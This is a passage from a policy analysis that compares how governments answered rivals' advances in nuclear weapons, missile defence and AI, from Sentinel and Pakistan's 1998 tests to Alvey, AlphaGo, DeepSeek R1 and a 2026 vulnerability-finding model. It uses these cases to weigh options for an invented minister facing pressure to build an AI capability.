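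The technical dissent reached the president. Lilienthal attached the committee's report to the AEC memorandum, which Truman forwarded to Acheson on 14 November. But few people had both the dissent and the facts needed to judge it. The committee's argument depended on the strength of the fission stockpile, and Kennan never knew how many bombs the country had. The public could not read most of the report until 1974.

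Staffing was an obstacle as well as secrecy. Truman's naval aide had suggested that the committee of three consult people of the standing of Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. Instead, the committee drew its staff from the agencies involved, and they kept largely to their own agencies' concerns. None of those agencies was responsible for an idea that combined detection technology with diplomacy.

Outsiders could see little of this before mid-January, but an official could have noticed several warning signs. Strauss and McMahon had their own ways of reaching the president, while most of the scientists who disagreed with them relied on a written report. Truman indicated his view before his committee had reported, and he hurried the committee because of newspaper articles, not because of news from Moscow or Los Alamos. When Acheson deleted the paragraph that reserved the decision on development,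 the official could have asked for a date for the president to review that decision. Smyth had already explained why stopping would be harder by then.

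## Offering something short of the programme

Even if the invented minister gains time, the third of the party that signed the opposition's motion will still expect an answer. Some of those MPs would settle for less than a funded programme. The minister could offer them an ally's guarantee, a smaller system than the one they want, or research without a decision to build.

An ally's guarantee suits people who mainly want protection. If the ally promises to respond to any attack on the grid, frightened voters may stop asking for a weapon, provided they believe the ally. The promise costs little money, but the ally will expect something in return, often a pledge not to build the weapon. A guarantee does not help people who want the programme for other reasons, such as a laboratory director who wants 40 new posts.

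A smaller system gives the director some of those posts and lets MPs tell voters that the government has acted. But it costs more, and by building it the government accepts that the danger is real. Critics can then ask why it chose a system too small to deal with that danger.

Research is usually the cheapest of the three options. It has to satisfy scientists and those MPs who think the country may need the weapon later. It can also create a group of specialists who want to go on and build the weapon, as India's peaceful nuclear explosion project did.

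### Sentinel: a small system announced in a speech against a large one

In the 1960s the US Army wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would use radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, refused year after year. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, gives three reasons. McNamara thought the equipment would soon be obsolete, he feared an arms race, and his analysts calculated that the same money would save more American lives if spent on civil defence and on missiles that could get through Soviet defences. Congress kept voting funds for an ABM system, and the administration left them unspent.

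By late 1966 refusing had become harder. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed the events that had made the question urgent. The Soviet Union was deploying intercontinental missiles faster than the latest forecast and had begun to build an ABM system around Moscow, and China had tested a nuclear-armed missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously wanted an American ABM system, and so did Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee.

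President Lyndon Johnson responded in his January 1967 budget message. According to Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, he promised to "take no action now to deploy" an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system and to seek talks with Moscow on limiting ABMs. If the talks failed, he would reconsider, and the budget included about $375 million for production in case he did. That month Johnson also consulted the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors. Herbert York, who was there, later wrote that none of them favoured a defence against Soviet missiles and that most also opposed one against China.

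The condition in Johnson's message soon became relevant. In June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Johnson and McNamara and rejected the idea that defensive systems were dangerous. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb the same month.

On 18 September McNamara spoke to newspaper editors in San Francisco. He spent most of the speech arguing that an ABM system could not protect the country from the Soviet Union, which could defeat any defence by firing more warheads and decoys than there were interceptors. He then announced that the United States would build a "thin" system, later named Sentinel, against the few simple missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. It would cost about $5 billion, according to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a press report of the time. McNamara also warned that people would press the government to expand the system, and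 he described a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons.

On 2 August, Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that McNamara had already drafted a speech announcing a thin system against China. That timing does not fit some reporters' guess, recounted in Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), that the White House had overruled McNamara at the last minute and that he had tacked the announcement on to a speech against ABMs. McNamara doubted the dates by which China was expected to have long-range missiles, but intended to accept them. Rostow thought that China had been very cautious in practice and that there was "no reason for panic".

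Morton Halperin, who worked for McNamara in the Pentagon, explained the decision as a bargain among officials. *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (Krepon, 2009) quotes him as saying that McNamara opposed the system but would not risk a rupture with Johnson over it. Johnson did not want to overrule either McNamara or the Chiefs completely, and the ABM was becoming a symbol of whether a politician took defence seriously. A thin system gave the Chiefs construction, which they expected to expand, and gave McNamara a public rationale that ruled out a large system.

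Spinardi reports that Johnson also feared Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap", as Democrats had used the missile gap against Republicans in 1960. According to Time's *The ABM*, people joked that Sentinel was a defence against Republicans rather than Chinese communists.

Halperin saw much of this himself, but he admits that some of his observations rest on guesses about the positions people took. He says that a study based on interviews confirms many of them, but notes that he was one of the people interviewed. Still, the rival explanation, that Johnson simply thought China dangerous enough to justify the system, is weak. Rostow and most of the scientists thought that American retaliation would deter China, and China did not field a missile that could reach most of the United States until 1981.

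### What the concession led to

Sentinel did not satisfy the people who had demanded an ABM system. The Joint Chiefs and Russell immediately described it as the first stage of a large defence against the Soviet Union. McNamara kept calling it a defence against China, and Johnson said nothing to settle the matter. According to Brookings, the early construction work looked no different from the start of a large system. Johnson could have avoided deployment by repeating the refusal he inherited, but his successor, Richard Nixon, would have to cancel an existing programme, and Nixon's instincts were against giving up a weapon without getting something in return.

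The concession created new opponents. Ten of the fifteen areas chosen for Sentinel were big cities, and residents who had ignored the argument about strategy objected to nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because the Soviet Union would want to destroy them first. In February 1969 Johnson's former vice-president came out against the system in *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System and Urges Arms Negotiations* (1969).

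Nixon's defence secretary halted Sentinel that month. In March Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but would start by protecting American missile silos. It was planned for up to twelve sites, mostly away from cities. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* concludes that each president chose the rationale that met his political needs at home. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger told him that some of the plan's supporters wanted to protect missiles and go no further, while others expected to propose a defence of the cities later. The Senate tied 50–50 on the key vote in August 1969, and the vice-president's vote saved the plan.

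Officials privately doubted that Safeguard would protect either the population or the missile silos. A Pentagon review late in 1969 estimated that all twelve sites together could absorb about 100 warheads aimed at the population. That might have stopped an early Chinese attack, but the same review considered Soviet attacks with 2,000 warheads. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out Soviet strike. Congress funded the defence of silos but not of the whole country.

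Talks with the Soviet Union settled the size of the system. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and the two governments cut this to one in 1974. The only American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost at once to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service the following February. By then ABM development had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, calls the vote the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own initiative.

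Supporters could argue that Sentinel had made the treaty possible. In 1967 Time's *The Missing Card* quoted an analyst who said that the United States needed a card to play in negotiations. The Soviet government agreed to talks in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to keep Sentinel's funding, and the chief Soviet delegate later said he worried that a thin system could grow into one that helped its owner to strike first. But the Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, which made it more willing to negotiate regardless of Sentinel. Burr adds that Soviet leaders had decided on their own that they did not want an ABM race.

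McNamara was right that a small system would bring demands for a large one, but he overestimated how hard they would be to resist. A hostile Congress and a treaty with the rival kept the system small. If the invented minister approves a small "defensive research cell", parliament would need a similar power to cap it, for example by voting separately on any increase in its staff or computing power.

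### South Korea: a guarantee that satisfied the president

South Korea's rival, North Korea, has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006, the last and largest in September 2017. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and would have to leave it to build a bomb legally. It has also had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953. Despite American protection, it started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, when President Nixon was withdrawing troops from Asia. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) attributes the end of that programme to American inducements and threats.

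Most South Koreans now tell pollsters that they want their country to have nuclear weapons, but the share depends on the question. The table compares surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research group; the Chey Institute, a foundation in Seoul; the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state research body; and CSIS, which asked only officials, scholars and others with influence over policy.

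| Survey | Question, in summary | In favour of a South Korean bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council, December 2021 | Do you support the country developing its own nuclear weapons? | 71% |
| Chicago Council, December 2021 | Which would you prefer: the country's own weapons, American weapons based in the country, or neither? | 67% (9% chose American weapons) |
| Chey Institute, late 2022 | Does the country need to develop its own nuclear weapons? | 77% |
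| KINU, spring 2023 | Should the country have nuclear weapons? | 60% |
| KINU, spring 2023 | Should it still have them if this brought a particular cost, such as sanctions or the end of the alliance? | under 40% |
| CSIS, early 2024 | Should the country have nuclear weapons? (experts and officials only) | about a third |

KINU's second question is closest to the decision a government would face, because a South Korean bomb would almost certainly bring some sanctions. The reactors that supply much of the country's electricity run on imported fuel, which exporters could withhold. The CSIS result is also the opposite of the pattern in India in 1964, when members of the elite demanded a bomb and most voters cared more about other things.

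On 11 January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol told his foreign and defence ministries that if the North Korean threat worsened, South Korea might ask for American tactical nuclear weapons or build its own, and that its scientists could build them quickly. He added that closer cooperation with the United States was the realistic choice for now. Conservative politicians had campaigned for a bomb for over a decade, but *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) treats Yoon's remark as a qualitative change because it brought the debate to the presidency.

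The United States answered on 26 April with the Washington Declaration, in which the two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss how the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. They also agreed to plan together how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. The United States promised visits by submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and one docked at Busan that July. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American president kept sole control of the weapons, so South Korea gained a right to be consulted but could neither order nor veto their use.

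The declaration did little to change public opinion. When the Chey Institute repeated its poll the following winter, 73% still thought the country needed its own bomb. But Yoon stopped suggesting that he might build one. The guarantee had to satisfy the people who could order a programme, and most voters who liked the idea of a bomb were not choosing their president on that issue. Yoon may also never have intended to build one. If he made the remark to get a better guarantee, it worked, and other allies will have noticed.

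Yoon fell from power after declaring martial law in December 2024. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, opposes a South Korean bomb but has sought capabilities that would bring the country closer to building one. In the autumn of 2025 President Donald Trump approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines, and the US government said it would support a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Enrichment and reprocessing are the two ways to make material for a bomb. Lee wants them for fuel, but they would also shorten the time a later president needed to build a weapon, so South Korea is strengthening its nuclear hedge while it has a guarantee.

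In June 2026, Chevreuil found that the declaration had tempered the debate but that politicians and experts in Seoul were still actively discussing a bomb. Some of the encouragement for a bomb comes from Washington. Dalton (2026) describes officials, politicians and analysts there and in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw who see merits in "friendly" proliferation, meaning nuclear weapons for American allies. If South Koreans come to believe that the United States would tolerate their bomb, an American threat to end the alliance over it will no longer restrain them.

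### Pakistan, May 1998: an offer that failed

Pakistan already had nuclear weapons when India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. It had assembled its first by the end of the 1980s but had never exploded one, and its governments had avoided declaring the country a nuclear power. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif therefore had to decide whether to test. On 28 May, Pakistan announced that it had exploded five devices, and two days later it announced a sixth.

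In the days after the Indian tests, President Bill Clinton telephoned Sharif several times and sent Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to Islamabad with General Anthony Zinni. They offered to deliver F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for but never received because American sanctions had blocked the sale in 1990. They also said Clinton would ask Congress to repeal the sanctions law and would provide economic and military aid. Sharif later claimed the aid was worth $5 billion. The United States did not offer to defend Pakistan against an Indian attack.

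Pakistani ministers had good reason to doubt even this limited offer. Clinton could not repeal the law himself and might fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. American threats were not very convincing either. Miller recounts that the United States waived its own sanctions during the war in Afghanistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. By 1998 Pakistanis had seen that Washington punished their nuclear programme only when it did not need their help.

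At home, the opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, threw her bangles into the crowd at a rally to suggest that Sharif was too timid to test. Religious parties demanded an explosion, newspaper editors warned him against giving in, and his own foreign minister publicly treated a test as certain. Two state laboratories competed to carry out the test. The army chief, by most accounts, left the decision to the cabinet. Only a few ministers, mainly those concerned with the economy, argued for waiting. Talbott later recalled Sharif telling him that if he did as Clinton asked, a fundamentalist would have replaced him by Talbott's next visit.

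India added to the pressure a week after its first test, when its home minister, L.K. Advani, warned Pakistan that the strategic situation had changed and told it to give up its policy on Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. The leaders of the main industrial powers had just met in Birmingham and condemned India, but they did not agree on joint sanctions, so Sharif could reasonably conclude that the punishment for testing would be bearable.

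Pakistan spent much of the 17-day delay preparing to test. The tunnels in Baluchistan had been ready for years, but the scientists said they needed about ten days to install the devices and seal them in. According to a widely repeated Pakistani account, Sharif gave the order around 18 May. If that is right, he had already decided for most of the period in which Clinton was still telephoning him.

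It is hard to tell how much the pressure at home mattered. Pakistani officers also wanted to prove that their weapons worked, now that a larger enemy had proved its own, and that alone might have led to a test. Sharif's remark to Talbott suggests that he thought he would lose office if he refused to test, but he also had a reason to say so to an American who was asking him to refuse. In either case, aircraft and aid might have pleased the air force and the finance ministry, but they gave frightened or angry voters neither protection from India nor a reply to it. Because a country either tests or does not, a smaller concession was hardly possible.

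Pakistan's tests had severe economic consequences. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions, international lending to the country stopped for a time, and on the day of the tests the government froze its citizens' foreign-currency accounts to prevent a run on its reserves.

### The cases that made less news

Pakistan, India and Sentinel are well known partly because the pressure was intense and the outcome was dramatic. Someone who read only about these cases would expect a rival's weapon to lead to a programme almost every time. Researchers correct for this by starting with all the countries that might have responded, including those where little happened.

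Nicholas Miller found that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a bomb after China's 1964 test, according to The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014). Only India built an arsenal. Miller argues that scholars have gone too far in dismissing nuclear dominoes, because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop the others. He also names Libya, Iraq, Iran and Syria as rivals of Israel that sought nuclear weapons at least partly in response to Israel's bomb. None of them had succeeded when he wrote in 2024.

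One in eight is too rough to use as a probability. Including Pakistan, which responded to India, would raise it to two in nine, while including neighbours that never considered a bomb would lower it. Military attacks and sanctions stopped some of the eight, so not all of them chose restraint. Still, the figures suggest that taking steps towards a weapon after a rival's test is fairly common, and that completing one is much rarer.

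Guarantees seem to be part of the reason. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees make the countries that receive them less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but it may not be large.

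Governments also choose which countries to protect, and this can bias a simple comparison of countries with and without guarantees. Guarantees will look less effective than they are if the United States tends to protect the countries in most danger, which also have most reason to want a bomb, and more effective if it tends to protect countries that have already agreed to do without one. Another reason for caution is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way towards a bomb despite an American guarantee (Ladha, 2017, *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*).

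Miller's comparison of individual allies helps to explain these exceptions. The United States stopped the nuclear programmes of West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan when it offered reassurance and threatened to weaken the security relationship if they went on. It failed with France, which it offered only inducements, though France's programme predated its doubts about American protection and owed much to a desire for status. It failed with Pakistan in the 1980s, when its threats were hollow and it withheld the stronger commitment Pakistan wanted. A guarantee seems to work best when the ally that gives it can take it away. That is uncomfortable for the minister who receives it, because the ally can use the same power to make other demands.

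In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes how countries keep the option of building a nuclear bomb without deciding to build one. He divides this hedging into three types, according to what holds the country back.

- A *technical hedger* faces no serious threat and acquires useful technology, such as enrichment, mostly for civil purposes.
- An *insurance hedger* faces a threat but has a nuclear ally. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb in case the ally leaves. Japan is the usual example.
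- A *hard hedger* faces a threat without such an ally and develops many of the parts of a weapon, but its politicians do not agree on building one. Sweden was in this position in the 1950s and 1960s.

The types differ in what would end the restraint. An insurance hedger's restraint depends on its ally, so a president in Washington who questions the alliance may alarm it more than another test by the rival. Only disagreement at home restrains a hard hedger, and a rival's demonstration may end that disagreement within weeks. If the invented country has no reliable ally, its "defensive research" would make it a hard hedger, and the minister should expect the next demonstration to threaten the limit more than the last one did.

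Hedging does not always end in a weapon, though. Miller found that civil nuclear energy programmes make a country more able to build a bomb but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. South Korea, which imported its reactor fuel, is an example. Unlike a secret laboratory that needs no foreign help, a civil project that depends on foreign suppliers may therefore restrain the government that runs it.

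This research is more reassuring about guarantees than the dramatic cases are. It offers much less evidence about smaller systems, because nobody seems to have counted how often they grow. ABM critics in 1969 were sure that Sentinel's successor would become unstoppable. It was stopped, but one missile system is not enough to establish a rule.

### Which of these would work for AI?

Research short of a decision has the closest equivalent in AI, because studying how attacks on a grid work also helps to defend it. But after the research, less work may remain than in a nuclear programme. A country that could enrich uranium still had to make the material, design a device and usually test it, which gave other governments time to notice and object. A laboratory that has built software to find weaknesses in its own country's grid might need only weeks to turn it against another country's. The minister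 should therefore ask how long the last step would take, and make sure that someone outside the laboratory would know if it began.

A security guarantee has only a partial equivalent for AI. An ally can promise to retaliate for a cyberattack that causes a blackout, but it would first have to establish who was responsible, and software is harder to trace than a missile. It could share its own best models, but it may later withdraw them, as the American restrictions on access showed. The United States made its help to West Germany conditional on restraint, but an ally would find that hard to do with AI because it could not easily see whether its partner had started a secret programme.

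A smaller system is the easiest of the three to announce and probably the hardest to keep small. The ABM Treaty limited sites, which satellites could count. An AI system can grow through more computing power, wider permissions or a new model from a supplier, without any new construction. If the minister offers a research cell that may attack only replica grids, the limit is a line in its access settings, which an official could change in an afternoon.

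## What governments did after rivals' advances in AI

Unlike the invented minister, real governments facing a foreign advance in AI have seldom had a public promise to defend, because few had renounced anything. They had been reluctant to pay for AI, or had planned rules that companies disliked, and people at home could then cite the news from abroad as an argument against that caution. Comparing these cases requires knowing what held each government back, who pressed it to act, how quickly it announced something and what came of the announcement.

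### Japan's Fifth Generation project

On 19 October 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry opened a conference in Tokyo to launch a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were meant to carry out many operations at once, understand speech and use AI. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) puts the planned cost at about £700 million. Japan had not yet built any of these machines, but many people in the West took the plan seriously because Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips.

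Britain had two reasons for caution. The first was a harsh review of AI research that the mathematician James Lighthill had published in 1973. Georghiou (2018) recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that Lighthill thought real benefits were at least 25 years away. According to *Lighthill Report*, a short web history, the review made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, although some research continued. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, treats the controversy as a case study in how scientists relate research to practical applications. That relationship would also be the weak point of the programme that followed. The second reason was that Margaret Thatcher's government had come to power in 1979 opposed to picking industrial winners.

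The campaign for a British programme began as a budget dispute. In September 1981 the council that funded university science planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by 25% over five years. Laurence Clarke of GEC, a large electronics company, and David Thomas of a government laboratory decided the best defence was to propose a national programme that would need far more money. The invitation to Tokyo arrived that month, and the campaign became a response to Japan.

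In January 1982 officials and academics spent four days at Abingdon, near Oxford, drafting a £250 million plan. Its declared focus was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name for AI that researchers had adopted to distance their work from Lighthill's criticism of the field. But only £60 million was for AI research and demonstrations, compared with £110 million for chips and chip design.

At a private meeting later that month, industrialists called for an inquiry and suggested John Alvey of British Telecom to lead it. Several of them knew him from his years in defence procurement. In July a minister told the House of Commons that British support for fifth-generation technology was "rather fragmentary" and that Alvey's committee would advise on what more was needed (Hansard, 1982). The industrialist responsible for the committee's chapter on chips mostly edited a draft for ESPRIT, a European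 research programme. *Project START* lists ESPRIT among the responses to Japan, but Keliher disagrees because the European Commission conceived it in 1979.

The committee reported in September 1982 and waited nearly eight months for an answer. Treasury officials sometimes tested such proposals by replacing the name of the technology with "Red Jelly". If the argument read just as well, the department had not shown why this technology deserved the money. The committee wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but Thatcher insisted on 50%. She also telephoned the head of GEC to ask for evidence that industry would lend staff.

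The British government announced the Alvey programme on 28 April 1983. It would cost £350 million over five years, of which the state would pay about £200 million from existing allocations, according to Hansard (1983). Lord Bruce, speaking for the Labour opposition, welcomed the government's "conversion" to public funding but complained about the delay. When another peer asked how much Japan was now spending, the minister had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report.

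By July 1985 the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985). Georghiou, who helped to evaluate the programme, judged that it largely met its technical aims and built up a community of researchers. But GEC, Plessey and other leading firms were losing ground, and few companies could exploit the results. One project had to use British hardware that someone likened to a Trabant and its American alternative to a Ferrari. Brian Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, conceded in *Look Back in Alvey* that it had produced few commercially successful products. Georghiou partly blames the government's refusal to support work close to the market, a restriction Thatcher kept even after she gave way on public funding.

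### The American response to Japan

The United States took longer to respond. In the mid-1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had become stricter about open-ended computing research. In September 1982 one of its office directors, Robert Kahn, proposed a six-year programme in chips, supercomputers and AI, costing $648–730 million. He justified the cost by citing competition with Japan and called AI the last bastion of American leadership in computing.

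Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, inflated the threat from Japan by using the gap claim, which they did not believe. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) reports that they had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" because it would help to sell the programme.

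Congress was easy to persuade. A 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI. Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. The main technical dissenters were Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two eminent computer engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, who doubted that AI was ready for the military uses DARPA promised. Their objections appeared in a report a year after the programme had received its funding.

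DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983, and President Reagan signed the budget law that funded it on 8 December. Over ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion and never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. It made progress in computing hardware, and its managers moved the successful parts into a new programme with a less ambitious name.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the computers that Western politicians had feared. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven thinks its main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, since European companies and universities had previously had very little contact. Britain and the United States gained from their research programmes, but neither needed the protection from Japan that their politicians had used to justify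 them.

### AlphaGo in Seoul and Beijing

In Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. No rival government was involved, and the program posed no security threat. Even so, the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Korean newspaper's Go correspondent as saying that the mood was gloomy after one defeat and many people drank.

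Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye's government promised 1 trillion won ($840 million) over five years for AI research, including support for an institute that several companies were setting up near Seoul. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the companies would found the institute first and the state would then fund its main projects. According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, Park called the country "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late.

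Officials probably had most of the five-year programme ready, or expected to work out the details later, since two days was hardly enough time to design it. The press had been worrying that South Korea was falling behind, and some academics complained that the money was going to industry (Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post quoting *Nature*). AlphaGo may have mattered mostly because it made a government announcement front-page news. Analysts later told the South China Morning Post that South Korean innovators were well behind and would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States.

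China published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. The plan's goals were to match the leading countries by 2020 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and its scientists had been arguing for a larger one. It had also seen the Obama administration publish an AI strategy in October 2016. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo's win helped people who already wanted a national effort, but China had no policy of restraint to overturn.

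### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out six weeks earlier. Anyone could download and run R1.

Most of the alarm was about money. Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had matched the Americans for less than $6 million. The figure actually came from a December report on V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1. The company counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

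2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek explained that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments. It also excluded salaries. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, which is closer to the cost of being able to do a successful training run than to the cost of the run itself. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, again excluding all earlier work.

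Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that V3 roughly followed an existing trend, in which the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, matching a $30 million model nine months later would cost

$30 million ÷ 4^0.75 ≈ $10.6 million.

On these illustrative numbers, DeepSeek's $5.6 million was impressively low, but still about half of what one might have expected. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and used the essay to call for tighter export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But anyone could check DeepSeek's own report to see whether he was right about what the $5.6 million covered.

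On 27 January, a week after the release, investors sold Nvidia shares and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The same day, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade and research collaboration with China in AI, but it made no progress. In early February two members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, and several agencies imposed their own bans.

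Unlike their predecessors in 1957, these legislators mostly wanted to hold the rival back or keep its product out. Few demanded that the state build a model, and a public programme would have added little because American companies were already spending far more than DeepSeek. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but Biden's officials had considered that step before R1, and Trump reversed it in July.

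Some of the most prominent American decisions of that fortnight were not responses to DeepSeek. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the day R1 appeared, as his party had promised in its 2024 platform. On 21 January he presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and other firms to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The firms had been discussing the plan since the previous year. His order of 23 January to remove barriers to American leadership in AI also came before the panic over DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave these policies a better justification, and it can easily look like their cause in later accounts.

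India's response was faster and more specific. On 30 January the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised that Indian developers would build a national AI model within four to eight months, or ten at most. Until then, influential Indians had doubted that building one was worthwhile. Nandan Nilekani, the entrepreneur behind India's digital identity system, had advised leaving large models to rich American firms and concentrating on ways to use them.

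Vaishnaw could move quickly because the cabinet had approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and officials had already held a tender for chips. DeepSeek mainly made an Indian model look affordable. Vaishnaw pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 chips, while India was making many times that number available. In the political penalty model, this demonstration lowered *c*, the apparent cost of building the capability, whereas most demonstrations raise *p*, the probability that the rival has it. If officials took $5.6 million as the price of the whole effort, they underestimated the cost.

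The government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025. Sarvam presented large models trained from scratch in February 2026, nearly 13 months after the promise and slightly past Vaishnaw's time limit. The models do not match the best American or Chinese ones, but they are useful to the government because they work in many Indian languages.

On 11 February, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Companies and investors had offered €150 billion of the total. She argued that R1's success showed the race was far from over and Europe could still catch up. In the same week, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In November, it proposed postponing the strictest duties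 in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

Europe was moving in this direction before January 2025. In a report to the Commission the previous September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had called for much more investment and fewer burdens on technology firms. The EU had selected its first seven "AI factories", smaller computing centres, in December. Companies had lobbied against the AI Act for years, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation at the Paris summit where von der Leyen spoke. DeepSeek probably affected the size and timing of InvestAI. The change to the AI Act came ten months later and had so many supporters that it is hard to attribute to DeepSeek.

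### Proposals for an American "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the U.S.-China commission called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bomb. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, too late to have influenced the recommendation.

Despite its name, the proposed project would have relied on private firms. The commission wanted Congress to authorise the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the materials they needed the highest priority in defence supply. The commission published no budget and little evidence about how close China was. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would react, since they could see a large desert compound full of chips and might sabotage it before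 the project succeeded.

Congress did not create the project, but officials continued to make the comparison. In early 2025 Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, described AI as a second Manhattan Project. On 24 November that year, Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission. The order described the mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition".

The Genesis Mission has a narrower purpose than the commission's proposal. The order behind it directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science and use them to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one problem. By mid-December it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including the main AI developers. The order appropriated no money and set no goal of reaching artificial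 general intelligence. The United States had reorganised and extended the work of its national laboratories, but it had not adopted the commission's plan, as the comparison with the Manhattan Project alone would suggest.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, a company in the United States, which was a friendly country to India, Britain, South Korea and Australia. Anthropic released the model to a small group of organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The model was exceptionally good at finding software weaknesses, which defenders could repair and attackers could exploit. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reports that the model had found 2,000 vulnerabilities in seven weeks and that Project Glasswing had no Indian members.

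India first sought access and protection. The finance minister told the banks to strengthen their defences, and the government set up a panel on the risks, led by the chairman of the State Bank of India. Officials also negotiated with the United States about joining Glasswing and pressed Anthropic to run its models on computers in India. Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Seeks Sovereign Hosting Of Anthropic's AI Models* reports that officials were considering whether to require foreign developers to work with Indian firms.

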